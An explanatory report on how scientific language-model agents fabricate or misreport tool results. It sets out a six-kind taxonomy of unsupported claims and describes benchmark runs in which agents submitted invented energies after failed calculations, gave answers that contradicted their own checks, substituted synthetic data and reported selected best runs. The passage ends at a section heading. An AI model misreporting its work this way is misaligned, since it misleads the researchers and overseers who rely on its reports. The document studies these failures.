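# Fabricated and misreported tool results in scientific language-model agents

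## How does a number travel from a tool to an agent's report?

A scientific language-model agent is a program that carries out research tasks by running scientific software, then reports the results in prose. Fabricated and misreported tool results are statements in those reports that the software's output does not support, such as an energy from a simulation that never ran. They are possible because a language model writes the report as new text after the calculations finish. The basic agent design has no step that compares the numbers in that text with those the software returned.

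A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and produces a continuation. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the input, and the process repeats. The tokens that go into the model at a given moment are its context, a term used in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A model by itself cannot open a file or run a calculation.

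The harness is the program around the model that runs tools and returns their output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic system as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, where the model can call tools, read what they return and decide what to do next. A tool is any program the harness makes available, such as a quantum-chemistry package or a database search. A tool call is the model's request, in a fixed format, that the harness run a named tool with given inputs. The tool output is what the tool actually returned, including error messages and files.

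Scientific agents now do much routine computational science. Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Gráfico*, asked their quantum-chemistry agent to compare the absorption spectra of a dye in two solvents. The agent searched for the molecule's possible shapes, ran more accurate calculations on five per solvent and wrote Python code to average the results. It calculated absorption maxima of 412.8 nanometres in water and 429.9 in n-heptane. Crucible, a set of 1,078 test tasks for chemistry agents, offers 75 specialised tools, including chemical synthesis planners, simulators of liquid-handling robots and a predictor of how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. Other agents dock molecules into protein structures, analyse gene and protein sequences or search the literature, and some take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished manuscript.

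The pattern goes back to 2023 and 2024. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and Coscientist combined a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory automation (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Crucible*). Sakana AI's first AI Scientist produced whole machine-learning papers in 2024. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun), a review of work up to September 2026, still lists ChemCrow and Coscientist as representative tool-using agents, but the models inside them are several generations old.

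### A constructed run, from request to report

Suppose a chemist asks an agent for the energy difference between two shapes of the butane molecule, the stretched "anti" form and the bent "gauche" form, as the first item in a survey of twenty small molecules. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The harness first assembles a context containing standing instructions, the chemist's request and a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and accepted inputs. The model then produces text. If all goes well, that text is a tool call such as `single_point(geometry="butane_gauche.xyz", method="MP2", charge=0)`, where MP2 is a standard approximation in quantum chemistry. The calculation has not run at this point. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, which other code has to carry out.

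A report can lose its link to a calculation as early as this step. The harness searches the model's text for a tool call. If it finds one, it runs the tool and continues the loop. If the model ends its turn without a call, the harness normally treats the text as the final answer. So if the model writes "I computed both energies with MP2" instead of making a call, the harness will deliver that claim like any other final answer.

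A call can also match the tool's input format but contain the wrong values. The model might name the file of a different molecule or give the wrong charge. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes calls follow the tool's input format. El Agente Gráfico also checks that the charge and the spin state (roughly, how many electrons are unpaired) are physically possible. Neither check can establish that the file is the one the chemist meant. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculation with the wrong spin state can still finish and return a plausible energy. A report may then quote the tool's number accurately but attribute it to the wrong physical system.

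Next the harness executes the call. Say the program returns −157.297430 hartree for the gauche form and, after a second call, −157.298412 hartree for the anti form (the hartree is the usual energy unit of quantum chemistry). The program could also crash or run out of time. The tool output is then an error message, and the run continues without an energy to report. In Crucible's quantum-chemistry tasks the agent gets 5, 10 or 30 minutes of computing time, depending on difficulty. When it runs out, the computational tools stop and the agent can only submit an answer, whether or not it has the value it needs.

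The output then has to reach the model as text. A quantum-chemistry program may print thousands of lines, with a provisional energy for each iteration before the final one, so harnesses often shorten what they pass on. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "observation interface" for the part of a harness that turns raw output into something the model can use. Pydantic's *Tool output limits*, the documentation for one library, gives three options for an overlong output: the harness can store it in full and let the model read and search slices of it, cut it short, or have a model summarise it. With the last two, the harness keeps no full copy and leaves a marker instructing the model to rerun the tool if it needs the rest. At this stage, the shortened text may omit the final energy, or the model may mistake a provisional energy for the final one.

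Whatever output remains is added to the context with the identifier of the call that produced it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the harness uses this identifier to match results to calls. The identifier is the last explicit link between the number and the calculation, because the ordinary prose that the model writes later has no such identifier.

The chemist wants the difference in kilocalories per mole, and neither output contains it. Subtraction gives 0.000982 hartree, and multiplying by about 627.5 gives 0.62 kcal/mol. The agent can run this arithmetic in a Python tool, which returns 0.62 as a tool output. The model can also do the arithmetic in its own text, but then no tool has computed the figure, and an error in the subtraction or the conversion carries into whatever follows.

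### What happens to the number while the agent keeps working

Nineteen molecules remain, and each one adds to the context. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the accumulated conversation each time. Bai and colleagues found that this carried-over text accounted for between 53% and 86% of their agent's token use, depending on the model. Because contexts also have a maximum size, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks at the end of each cycle whether the conversation has passed a threshold for compaction, which shortens the history the model receives.

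One method deletes old tool outputs. By default, the procedure in Anthropic's *Context editing* begins once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder, but leaves the calls visible. The butane agent's context then shows that it ran a calculation on gauche butane, but not the result. The energy is kept only if the model wrote it down somewhere else. The agent can rerun the calculation or open a saved file before reporting the energy, but the loop doesn't require it to do either.

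The other common method replaces the older conversation with a summary that the model itself writes, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. A summary of the butane work might read "gauche 0.62 kcal/mol above anti", or "small gap, about 0.6", or it might reverse the two forms. The original outputs are no longer in the context, so the model's later text relies on whichever version the summary contains. For one form of compaction, Anthropic's default is to instruct the model to include key outputs and important discoveries, but the model chooses which values to write and to how many digits. Anthropic also lists tasks that need precise recall of early details, or exact state across many variables, as less suited to this form of compaction, and a survey of twenty molecules with two energies each is a task of that kind.

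Results are retold in the same way when they pass between agents. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on an agent for designing and manufacturing rockets, describes harnesses in which a main agent can hand a task to a subagent with a separate context. The main conversation receives a summary of the subagent's final response. If a subagent had done the butane calculations, the main agent would write its report from that summary and might never receive the raw outputs.

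Some designs avoid making the model retype some data. El Agente Gráfico, for example, passes large objects such as wavefunction data between calculations in memory. This protects the inputs of later calculations from copying errors, but the model still has to write out any value it reports in its prose answer.

### The report as new text

At the end, the model writes, "Gauche butane lies 0.62 kcal/mol above the anti form." It generates this sentence like any other, one token at a time from the context. Language models usually copy a number correctly when it is in their context, but they learned to do this in training, and the harness does not enforce it. If the model wrote 0.26 instead, or attributed 0.62 to pentane, the harness would still deliver the sentence.

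In an example from OpenAI's guide, a weather tool returns a data object with two fields, a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The application sends this object back to the model, which replies that the weather in Paris today is 25C. The guide lists five steps, ending with receiving the model's response, and none of them compares that response with the object. Strict mode does not make this comparison either, since it governs the format of calls. A format can require a field to contain a number, but it cannot require that number to match the one a tool returned earlier.

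The origin of a figure can quickly become hard to see, even when the agent does its job well. Liu and colleagues reproduce a run in which the model GLM-5.3 had to find the energy difference between two forms of a molecule within 600 seconds of computing time. It completed ten energy calculations and, with 26.8 seconds left, combined the results by hand as −9.394 + 3.956 + 0.040 + 0.542 = −4.86 kcal/mol. The addition is correct. The model also listed a cruder estimate of −4.80, which came from a single method with a small basis set (the set of functions a program uses to describe the electrons), and then submitted −4.8.

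−4.86 rounds to −4.9, so the submitted figure matches the cruder estimate better than the combined one. The benchmark's reference value is −5.44 with a tolerance of 1.0, and the answer earned full marks. But someone who received only the answer line could not tell which estimate it came from, or that the model had done part of the arithmetic without a tool. Models in Crucible averaged about 7 to 15 tool calls per task, which gives many opportunities to lose track of where a number came from.

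### The log, the files and the agent's own account

A finished run leaves three records, and they differ in who wrote them.

The execution log is the record of calls and tool outputs that the harness writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instrumenting every step for logging and debugging among a harness's standard duties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a broader record, the transcript. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the transcript also includes the task instruction and the model's commentary and reasoning. The model may claim in its commentary to have run a calculation, but only a recorded call and its output show that the calculation ran.

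Compaction normally leaves the log intact. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a page about the institute's evaluation software Inspect, explains that compaction shortens only the input the model sees and keeps the full message history. The log can therefore still contain an energy that was no longer in the model's context when it wrote the report. But if the harness cut a long output and kept no copy, the log may hold only the cut version. And when a model provider runs a tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search and some code execution, the user depends on the provider's record of what ran.

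Artifacts are the files a run leaves behind, such as result tables, scripts, notebooks and figures. They can be strong evidence, depending on how they were created. A simulation program can write its energies to disk without the model typing them, but an agent can also create a file called `results.csv` with a text-editing tool, in which case the model wrote the numbers just as it wrote the report. The model also writes the notes that agents save before compaction. Distinguishing the two kinds of file usually requires the log, which shows which call created the file and with what content.

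The agent's own account is the final report and the summaries and notes the model wrote along the way. Crucible's optimisation tasks show why a grader might not rely on this account. The agent has a limited number of experiments to find the reaction conditions with the highest yield, and the grader scores the best conditions the agent tested. An answer that names untested conditions scores zero, however good they are.

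For butane, the log would contain two calls and two energies in hartree, and the working directory might hold the program's output files. The report would contain 0.62 kcal/mol, which appears in neither the log nor the files unless the agent used a tool to do the subtraction. Anyone checking it has to find the right pair of energies and redo the calculation.

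## In what ways can a report depart from what the tools returned?

The butane figure was correct, but a reader would have had to redo a subtraction to confirm it. When a reported figure is wrong, the right check depends on the cause, because a copying error leaves different traces from a calculation that was never run. An unsupported claim is any statement in a report that the execution log and artifacts do not support, whatever the cause. Such claims fall into six kinds, all of which can occur in reports on a single small log.

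Suppose a chemist asks an agent how much lower in energy three folded shapes of a flexible molecule, A, B and C, are than its stretched-out shape. The agent makes one tool call for each. The run for A returns −7.42 kcal/mol and the run for B returns −6.10 kcal/mol. The run for C fails to converge, meaning its successive approximations never settle on an energy, and the tool returns an error message.

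An accurate report would give the two energies and state that there is none for C. It could also state that A lies 1.32 kcal/mol below B. No tool output contains 1.32, but the log supports the figure because it is the difference between the two returned energies.

### Six kinds of unsupported claim

A never-run action is a calculation, search or experiment that appears in the report but not in the log. In this example, the report might include the sentence "Repeating all three runs with a larger basis set gave the same order," although the log contains only three calls, none of them a repeat. Often the agent did do most of the work it describes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined an automated judge's verdicts on 135 papers written by AI agents. Typical complaints were that an agent claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the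 logs recorded 320, or ten seeds (repetitions with different random starting values) when it had run nine.

An invented value is a number that does not appear in any tool output and could not be derived from one. For example, an agent reported that "C lies 6.85 kcal/mol below the stretched form", but the calculation it attempted gave no energy.

An altered number is a value that a tool returned and the model changed in its report. For example, a tool returns −7.42 kcal/mol and the model writes "A lies 7.24 kcal/mol below the stretched form." Telling altered values from invented ones takes judgment. The swapped digits here suggest that the model miscopied −7.42, but if it had written 7.9, nobody could tell whether it had miscopied the output or ignored it.

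A misattributed number is a real value that the report gives for the wrong experiment, metric or run, as in "C lies 6.10 kcal/mol below the stretched form" when that energy belongs to B. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found several versions of this error in the agents' papers. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline run. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many gates, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timing in seconds.

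An agent misreads an output when it attributes a number to the right run but gets the number's meaning wrong. For example, it might report that "A lies 7.42 kJ/mol below the stretched form" when the difference is 7.42 kcal/mol, or about 31.0 kJ/mol. Mistaking a provisional energy for the final one is the same kind of error.

An unsupported interpretation is an explanation or conclusion that no analysis in the run tested or supports. For example, "A is lowest because an internal hydrogen bond stabilises it" may well be true, but the agent never looked for a hydrogen bond. "A is the most stable of the three" is also unsupported, because there is no energy for C to compare, but this is easier to miss because the claim sounds like a plain reading of the results.

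An unsupported claim can rest on correct numbers. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent whose abstract opened with a simple forecasting model beating a neural network by 22.4%. The figure was calculated correctly, but the neural network had an R² of 0.076, meaning that it explained under 8% of the variation in the data. Beating such a weak model is no evidence that the simple one is good. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section but kept it in the abstract. Similarly, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, report that their materials-science agent sometimes returned a wrong equation even when it appeared to fit the data well.

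### Made-up inputs and selected results

Two practices are harder to place, because in both of them a report can copy its numbers faithfully from a calculation that really ran.

Suppose the agent cannot find the structure file for C, makes up plausible coordinates and runs the calculation on those. This time the program converges, and the report copies the energy correctly. But the report falsely implies that the structure was the chemist's, when no call ever read such a file. The never-run action here is reading the input file, which comes before the energy calculation, so a checker who only compares energies will miss it.

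Chen, Zhao and colleagues found in *FABSCORE* that this substitution of synthetic data for the real data a paper described was the most common form of what they call data fabrication. Their example is a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as primary authors. It claimed a 15–30% relative improvement in F1, a standard classification score, on real datasets. The code contained a comment about "creating synthetic data" for demonstration, and the scores were typed in as constants, so this paper also had invented values.

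The other practice is to run an experiment many times and report only the best result. If an agent trains the same model with ten seeds and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the method looks better than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI. In it, agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules.

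Whether reporting only selected results makes a claim unsupported depends on how the report describes them. A chemist looking for a molecule's most stable shape wants the lowest energy from many runs, so a report can give only that energy. Presenting the best of ten runs as a method's usual performance is an unsupported interpretation, because the other nine runs contradict it. If the paper calls the best score an average, the number is misattributed.

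### Deciding which kind a statement is

A checker can usually place a statement by asking five questions in order.

1. Did a call run that could have produced this? The execution log answers this. If it has no such call, the statement describes a never-run action, and any number attached to it needs no further sorting. The same question applies to the inputs, since the log also shows whether a call fetched the data or the model typed it.
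2. Did the call return a usable value? The tool output answers this, including its error messages. If the harness cut the output short, the program's own output file may be the only complete copy. When there was no usable value, as with C, the report can only state the failure. Any number it gives for that run is unsupported, and the next two questions show which kind it is.
3. Does the reported value occur in the outputs, or follow from them by arithmetic? The checker needs the tool outputs and the files that programs wrote, leaving out files whose contents the model typed. If the value is absent, it is an altered number where a slip from the right value would explain it, and otherwise an invented one.
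4. Does the value belong to the quantity named? The call's inputs, the identifier that ties the output to the call and the labels inside result files answer this. A value from another run or metric is misattributed. One from the right run with the wrong unit, or from the wrong line of its output, is misread.
5. Does the conclusion follow? Here the checker needs the whole record, including any analysis scripts, and some knowledge of the field. If nothing in the run tested the conclusion, it is an unsupported interpretation.

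The third and fourth questions are easy to confuse, and confusing them lets misattributed numbers through. One paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder (a component that compresses data). Short, round numbers are common in large sets of files, and this one occurred 24 times in the agent's files. But the best match was a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number did not come from the result the paper's sentence described.

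Some sentences fail more than one question. For example, the sentence "C lies 6.10 kcal/mol below the stretched form, so all three folded shapes are stable" contains a misattributed number and a conclusion that depends on it. Recording the earliest failure makes sense because later ones often follow from it.

### Where published taxonomies disagree

Chen and colleagues also label a claim by its earliest failure, but they use the word fabrication broadly. It covers any discrepancy between the method in a paper and the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. A coding agent reads the repository, runs the code where necessary and classifies each mismatch as data, experiment or result fabrication. In their instructions, reporting one run's output under another run's name counts as result fabrication, even if the value appears in the files.

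Alfaqeeh and colleagues define fabrication as reporting a number that was never produced, and they treat a value from the wrong run as a separate problem. Their annotators set aside numbers that were settings rather than results, and labelled the rest as traceable, wrong source or not found. They do not assume that a "not found" number was fabricated, since the agent may have computed it without saving it or quoted it from the literature.

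Fei and colleagues classify whole research runs using 45 failure patterns, covering everything from planning to self-review. They separate "invented evidence", such as numbers for runs that never happened, from "unsupported claims", a term that has a narrower meaning in their paper than in this report.

Applied to six unsupported sentences about A, B and C, one of each kind, these definitions would give roughly the following labels.

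| Unsupported sentence | Chen and colleagues | Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs that never happened | not assessed (no number) | not assessed (no number) | unsupported claim |
| Invented 6.85 for C | result fabrication | not found | invented evidence |
| 7.42 altered to 7.24 for A | result fabrication | not found | no pattern of its own |
| B's 6.10 given for C | result fabrication | wrong source | no pattern of its own |
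| 7.42 with the wrong unit | result fabrication | no rule for units | no pattern of its own |
| Hydrogen-bond explanation | not assessed (no number) | not assessed (no number) | unsupported claim |

The disagreement is sharpest when evidence is missing altogether. Chen and colleagues tell their coding agent to call a reported number unverifiable if the experiment behind it left no code or output, because a fabrication verdict needs visible evidence that contradicts the paper. Swapped digits can therefore count as fabrication in their scheme, while an entirely invented experiment may not. By contrast, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the 135 papers, has an integrity check that a paper fails if it contains either fabrication or unverifiable claims.

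Made-up input data also gets conflicting labels. Chen and colleagues treat it as the most basic type of fabrication, which overrides the other two types. Alfaqeeh and colleagues check only whether a recorded result supports the number, so they could label an energy computed from invented coordinates as traceable unless the result file showed the substitution.

Rates from these studies therefore cannot be compared directly, even where they all use the word fabrication. The studies also count different things. Chen and colleagues count individual results and figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues leave out whole numbers and values with a single significant digit, and Fei and colleagues count the research runs in which a pattern appears at least once. Lee and colleagues fail a whole paper if it misses one integrity criterion. By that rule, 114 of their 135 papers failed (84%), but when Alfaqeeh and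 colleagues counted the criteria separately in the same judgments, 469 of 2,376 had failed (about 20%).

How a reported value is labeled also depends on the available evidence. Researchers who rerun the code can confirm a value that the agent never saved, but those who only search saved files have to mark the same value as not found. To compare two agents fairly, researchers would have to label both sets of reports using the same definitions and the same kinds of records.

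None of these labels establishes intent. Chen and colleagues' instructions to their coding agent describe reporting one run's result as another's as "deliberate", but the only evidence in their example is that the number matches the wrong run, and a copying mistake would produce the same match. Lee and colleagues call the 114 failed papers "not honest" because each paper mismatched its records. A log shows which tools ran and what they returned, but not why the model wrote 7.24. Research-misconduct rules, by contrast, treat a false result as fabrication only if the person responsible had a particular state of mind.

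## What have tests of chemistry and materials agents found?

Most tests of chemistry agents compare the final answer with a reference value, so they score a wrong answer the same whether the agent accurately reported a poor calculation or gave a number that no calculation produced. Evidence of misreporting therefore comes mostly from individual runs published in enough detail for readers to compare the answer with the tool outputs.

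Liu and colleagues drew Crucible's tasks from 18 published datasets. The tasks cover molecular design, synthesis planning, laboratory protocols, the optimisation of reaction conditions, simulation and the interpretation of measurements. Fixed programs, rather than another language model, grade the answers. The 14 models tested include GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two Gemma models, but none of the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score, 0.545 out of 1, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had the lowest, 0.302. Every model scored at least twice as high with the tools as without them.

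Liu and colleagues also sorted the 9,587 answers that fell short of full marks. Their categories describe the answer itself, such as an unreadable submission or an inaccurate value, and leave open whether the tool outputs supported it. In the simulation tasks, about 78% of failures were inaccurate values, and some of those were correct copies of energies from an unsuitable method. Crucible therefore supplies cases of unsupported claims but no rate for them. (Lee and colleagues' benchmark of machine-written papers, which includes computational chemistry, does compare reports with records.)

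### A conformer energy with half the calculations missing

The clearest case concerns the energy difference between two conformers (different shapes of the same molecule). Chemists calculate these energies using a basis set, a set of functions that describes the electrons. A larger basis set gives a more accurate energy but takes far more computing time, and no finite set removes the error completely. Chemists therefore calculate the energy with a smaller and a larger set, then extrapolate to the energy an infinitely large set would give, called the complete-basis-set (CBS) limit.

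A common rule, used for the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding one another, assumes that the error shrinks with the cube of the set's size number X:

E(X) = E(CBS) + A/X³

Two energies are enough to solve for the two unknowns, E(CBS) and A. With sets of size 3 and 4, the result is E(CBS) = (64·E(4) − 27·E(3))/37.

The most accurate methods are too slow to run with large basis sets. In a focal-point calculation, the chemist runs the accurate method with a smaller set and uses a faster method to estimate how much a larger set would change the result. GLM-5.3-Flash did this properly in a Crucible task about the energy barrier for joining three acetylene molecules into benzene. It took every energy from a calculation on the molecules in the reaction. The accurate method, CCSD(T), gave 51.1 kcal/mol with a set of size 3. The faster method, MP2, gave 43.6 with the same set and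 42.7 with size 4, which puts its limit for an infinitely large set near 42.1, or 1.5 lower than at size 3. The agent subtracted this difference from the CCSD(T) result and submitted 49.57, close to the reference of 50.24.

In the conformer task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations for a complete-basis-set (CBS) scheme. The tool rejected four for exceeding the computing budget. The model wrote that the remaining results were "not enough for CBS". It then estimated the missing energy by scaling the correction for the other conformer, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value.

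Scaling is a poor substitute here because the answer is the difference between two conformers' energies. If a larger basis set lowered both energies equally, the correction would cancel out. Only the difference between the two corrections affects the answer, and the agent assumed that difference. The submitted answer combines real tool outputs with an energy that no run returned, so it counts as an invented value.

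A chemist might still accept 4.50 as a rough estimate if the agent labelled it as one. But Crucible's answer field for these tasks takes only a single energy, so the agent could not add that caveat to its submission. It also had nothing to gain by withholding the number, because a run without a gradable answer scores zero. The case shows that a model will fill a gap and submit the result, but not whether it would have hidden the gap in a prose report.

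### Submissions with no calculation behind them

In another run, the agent submitted an energy difference without having obtained an energy for either molecule. The task supplied two isomers of C₆H₈ (molecules with the same atoms connected differently) and asked for the energy difference within 300 seconds of computing time. MiMo-V2.6-Flash started with slow calculations on both molecules, expecting each to take 30 to 90 seconds. The tool stopped the first after 120 seconds, when the budget ran out, and never started the second. The model wrote "I have no energies", added up rough contributions from the changed bonds and submitted +7.0 kcal/mol. The reference value is −4.8 kcal/mol, so the answer had the wrong sign. Because the task was to compute the energy difference, the submission also falsely implied that the calculations had finished.

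GLM-5.3-Flash did something similar when it ran out of time before calculating a pKa, a measure of acidity. It estimated the value from related compounds and submitted 2.6, but the measured value was 5.03. This is a weaker example of misreporting because the task asked for a prediction of the measured value and did not specify a computational method.

Agents can also corrupt correct results when copying them. In a synthesis-planning task, GLM-5.3 found ten routes to a drug-like molecule, all of which passed the grader's validator. A program had written the routes to a file, but the model retyped them into a submission of 13,097 characters. It closed a bracket in the wrong place after the third route, an error that was visible only because it broke the format. The grader could not read the submission, and the run scored zero.

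### Answers that contradict the agent's own checks

Some of Crucible's design tasks ask for a molecule that cannot exist, so the right response is an empty answer. Liu and colleagues report on seven such tasks, although their table of sources lists nine. In 98 attempts at the seven tasks, the 14 models submitted a molecule 90 times.

The model made some of these submissions after stating that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". Those are unsupported claims, because its own analysis had ruled out the molecule it submitted as a solution. In other attempts the model may have missed the conflict, which is a chemistry mistake rather than a misreport. The figure of 90 includes both, so it is an upper limit on the number of unsupported claims.

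DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contradicted its own analysis in a more routine task, identifying the crystalline substances in a heated powder from its X-ray diffraction pattern. When the agent added calcium hydrogen phosphate to its fit, the error fell only from 0.138 to 0.128, and this came from stretching the substance's peaks to the maximum width allowed. The model wrote that the substance was "not a real phase". When the run reached its context limit and the harness prompted it for a final answer, the model listed calcium hydrogen phosphate anyway, because it expected the starting materials to produce it. The correct answer was calcium carbonate plus an unidentified substance.

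In a third task, GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein during a simulation. It found that the stored data split the protein across the edges of the simulation box, which inflated the movement to as much as 2.27 nanometres. After it corrected for this, the maximum was 0.23 nanometres. It then submitted the uncorrected series, guessing that the benchmark's reference script had skipped the correction, and left the corrected file beside it. Searching the run's files for the submitted values would not reveal the problem, because they are all genuine tool outputs, but a later analysis in the same log shows that they are inflated.

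Agents sometimes continue even when a single line of tool output contradicts them. While converting a patent procedure into a protocol, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next entered a structure code meant to represent 2,6-dimethylmorpholine, a compound that contains oxygen. The lookup tool returned the formula C₇H₁₅N, which has no oxygen. The model continued, and the finished protocol specified a different chemical.

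### How often agents leave evidence unused

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for broader patterns in more than 25,000 runs. The runs covered eight domains, including molecular simulation, synthesis planning, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying compounds from spectra. They tested three models released before 2026 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) in two kinds of harness. The choice of model affected success far more than the harness did.

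The widely quoted percentages come from a much smaller sample of 626 runs, according to the paper's appendix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted each run into a graph. It labelled the messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer, then drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. It gave a supporting quotation for each link. The researchers then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later step, and a hypothesis counted as an untested claim if no link connected it to a test.

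| Pattern found at least once in a run | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief revised in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The per-model figures come from an appendix table and are consistent with the overall figures. The introductory text in the same part of the appendix gives different numbers, including revision after contrary evidence in only 4% of Claude's runs and 1% of GPT-4o's. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 26%, so the table is the safer source.

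None of these patterns is a false report in itself. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list. That is bad research, but a report of the run could still be accurate. Similarly, an "untested claim" here is a hypothesis the agent never tried to check. It becomes an unsupported interpretation only if the report presents it as a finding.

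Leaving a contradiction unresolved is closer to misreporting. This happened in 23% of Claude's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. In one example, the agent's proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy but still gave the structure as its final answer. In a molecular simulation, GPT-4o mistook a directory in a file listing for a file of simulation parameters. It blamed the resulting errors on the heating rate and kept that explanation through three failures.

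The method may overstate how much evidence agents ignore. The main patterns depend on missing links, and the annotating model had instructions to omit any link it was unsure of. It also read the messages in windows of 20, so it could miss that an agent used a piece of evidence much later. Three experts reviewed 25 of the graphs and agreed with the annotations 95.7% of the time, but they mainly checked the labels and links the model had made rather than those it had left out.

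Ríos-García and colleagues had two experts annotate 773 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The experts applied the label "hallucination" 268 times, to steps in which the agent asserted fabricated or unjustified content. GPT-4o received 139 of these labels when it wrote its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, and 28 when it used structured tool calls. Because the label also covers unjustified statements other than made-up results, and applies to steps during a run, the count is not the number of false final reports.

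The same experts marked 87 steps in which an agent said it could not solve the task. They marked final answers submitted without enough justification about twice as often (178 times).

### A good fit to the wrong equation

In materials science, an agent can report accurate statistics and still draw an unsupported conclusion. The agent built by Alfred and Sundararaghavan has to recall an equation, write it as code and fit it to measured data. With the Hall–Petch relation, which connects a metal's strength to the size of its crystal grains, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both recalled the right form and completed the fit in seven iterations. Results were less reliable with Kuhn's equation, a more specialised relation between the length of certain chain-like molecules and an energy gap between their electron levels, though GPT-5 recovered it better than GPT-4.

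Several equations can fit the same small dataset about equally well, so a good fit did not guarantee the right equation. If no analysis in the run distinguishes between them, the claim that one governs the material is an unsupported interpretation.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan designed the harness to stop some failures from reaching a report. If the model does not produce a working equation, the agent can retry, and the run halts if it still has none. The harness stores no fallback equation, so the agent cannot complete the task with a formula the model did not supply. A failed plot only triggers a warning, and the run continues. The test before fitting checks that the code runs and returns values in a plausible range, so a wrong equation that meets both conditions can still reach the fit.

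## What have tests of biology and data-analysis agents found?

Biological data analyses usually run several programs in sequence, each using the previous one's output file. Data an agent makes up at an early step can affect every later file. Most large biology benchmarks would not reveal this, because they score only the answers or result files an agent submits.

### From sequencing reads to a conclusion

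A common task starts with RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in a sample. Suppose a biologist gives an agent data from three treated and three untreated cell cultures and asks what the treatment does. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The raw data are millions of reads, short stretches of sequence from the cells' RNA. One program matches the reads to genes and writes a table of counts. A second program compares the two groups. If a gene averages 200 reads in the untreated cultures and 800 in the treated ones, its log2 fold change is log2(800/200) = 2. The program also calculates a p-value for each gene, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect on the gene. With 20,000 genes, about 1,000 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so the program adjusts them. The usual method in essence multiplies each p-value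 by the number of genes and divides the result by the p-value's rank. If the 40th-smallest p-value is 0.00004, it becomes 0.00004 × 20,000 / 40 = 0.02.

A third program looks for groups of related genes among those that changed. Suppose 500 genes changed, and 20 of them are on a list of 200 inflammation genes. About five would be on the list by chance alone. The agent then writes, "The treatment triggers inflammation."

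An error at any of these steps can leave the report unsupported. At the end, the conclusion is an unsupported interpretation, because the overlap of 20 genes does not show whether those genes became more or less active, and some of them may suppress inflammation. In the middle, the agent might quote 0.00004 as the adjusted p-value, which is a misread output. A checker could find both errors by comparing the report with the tables. But if the agent could not open one sample's file and simulated its counts, the report would still match the tables, and only the call that created the counts would show the problem.

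Fei and colleagues describe a real run in which Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated zinc levels in cells and got the baseline wrong. Its value for normal cells was 0.46 picomolar, although the normal range in its own report was about 10 to 100 picomolar. The log contains repeated claims of 640-fold and 1,300-fold increases in cancer cells. Relative to the report's normal range, the larger increase would be between 6-fold and 60-fold.

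In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rebuilt a method for estimating a sample's time of day from gene activity and tested it on synthetic data. The program gave roughly the same time for every sample, and its accuracy was 16.7%, the rate expected by chance. This suggests that the program was broken, but the agent presented the failure as a finding about which features of biological data the method relies on.

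### A diagnostic study of 100 research tasks

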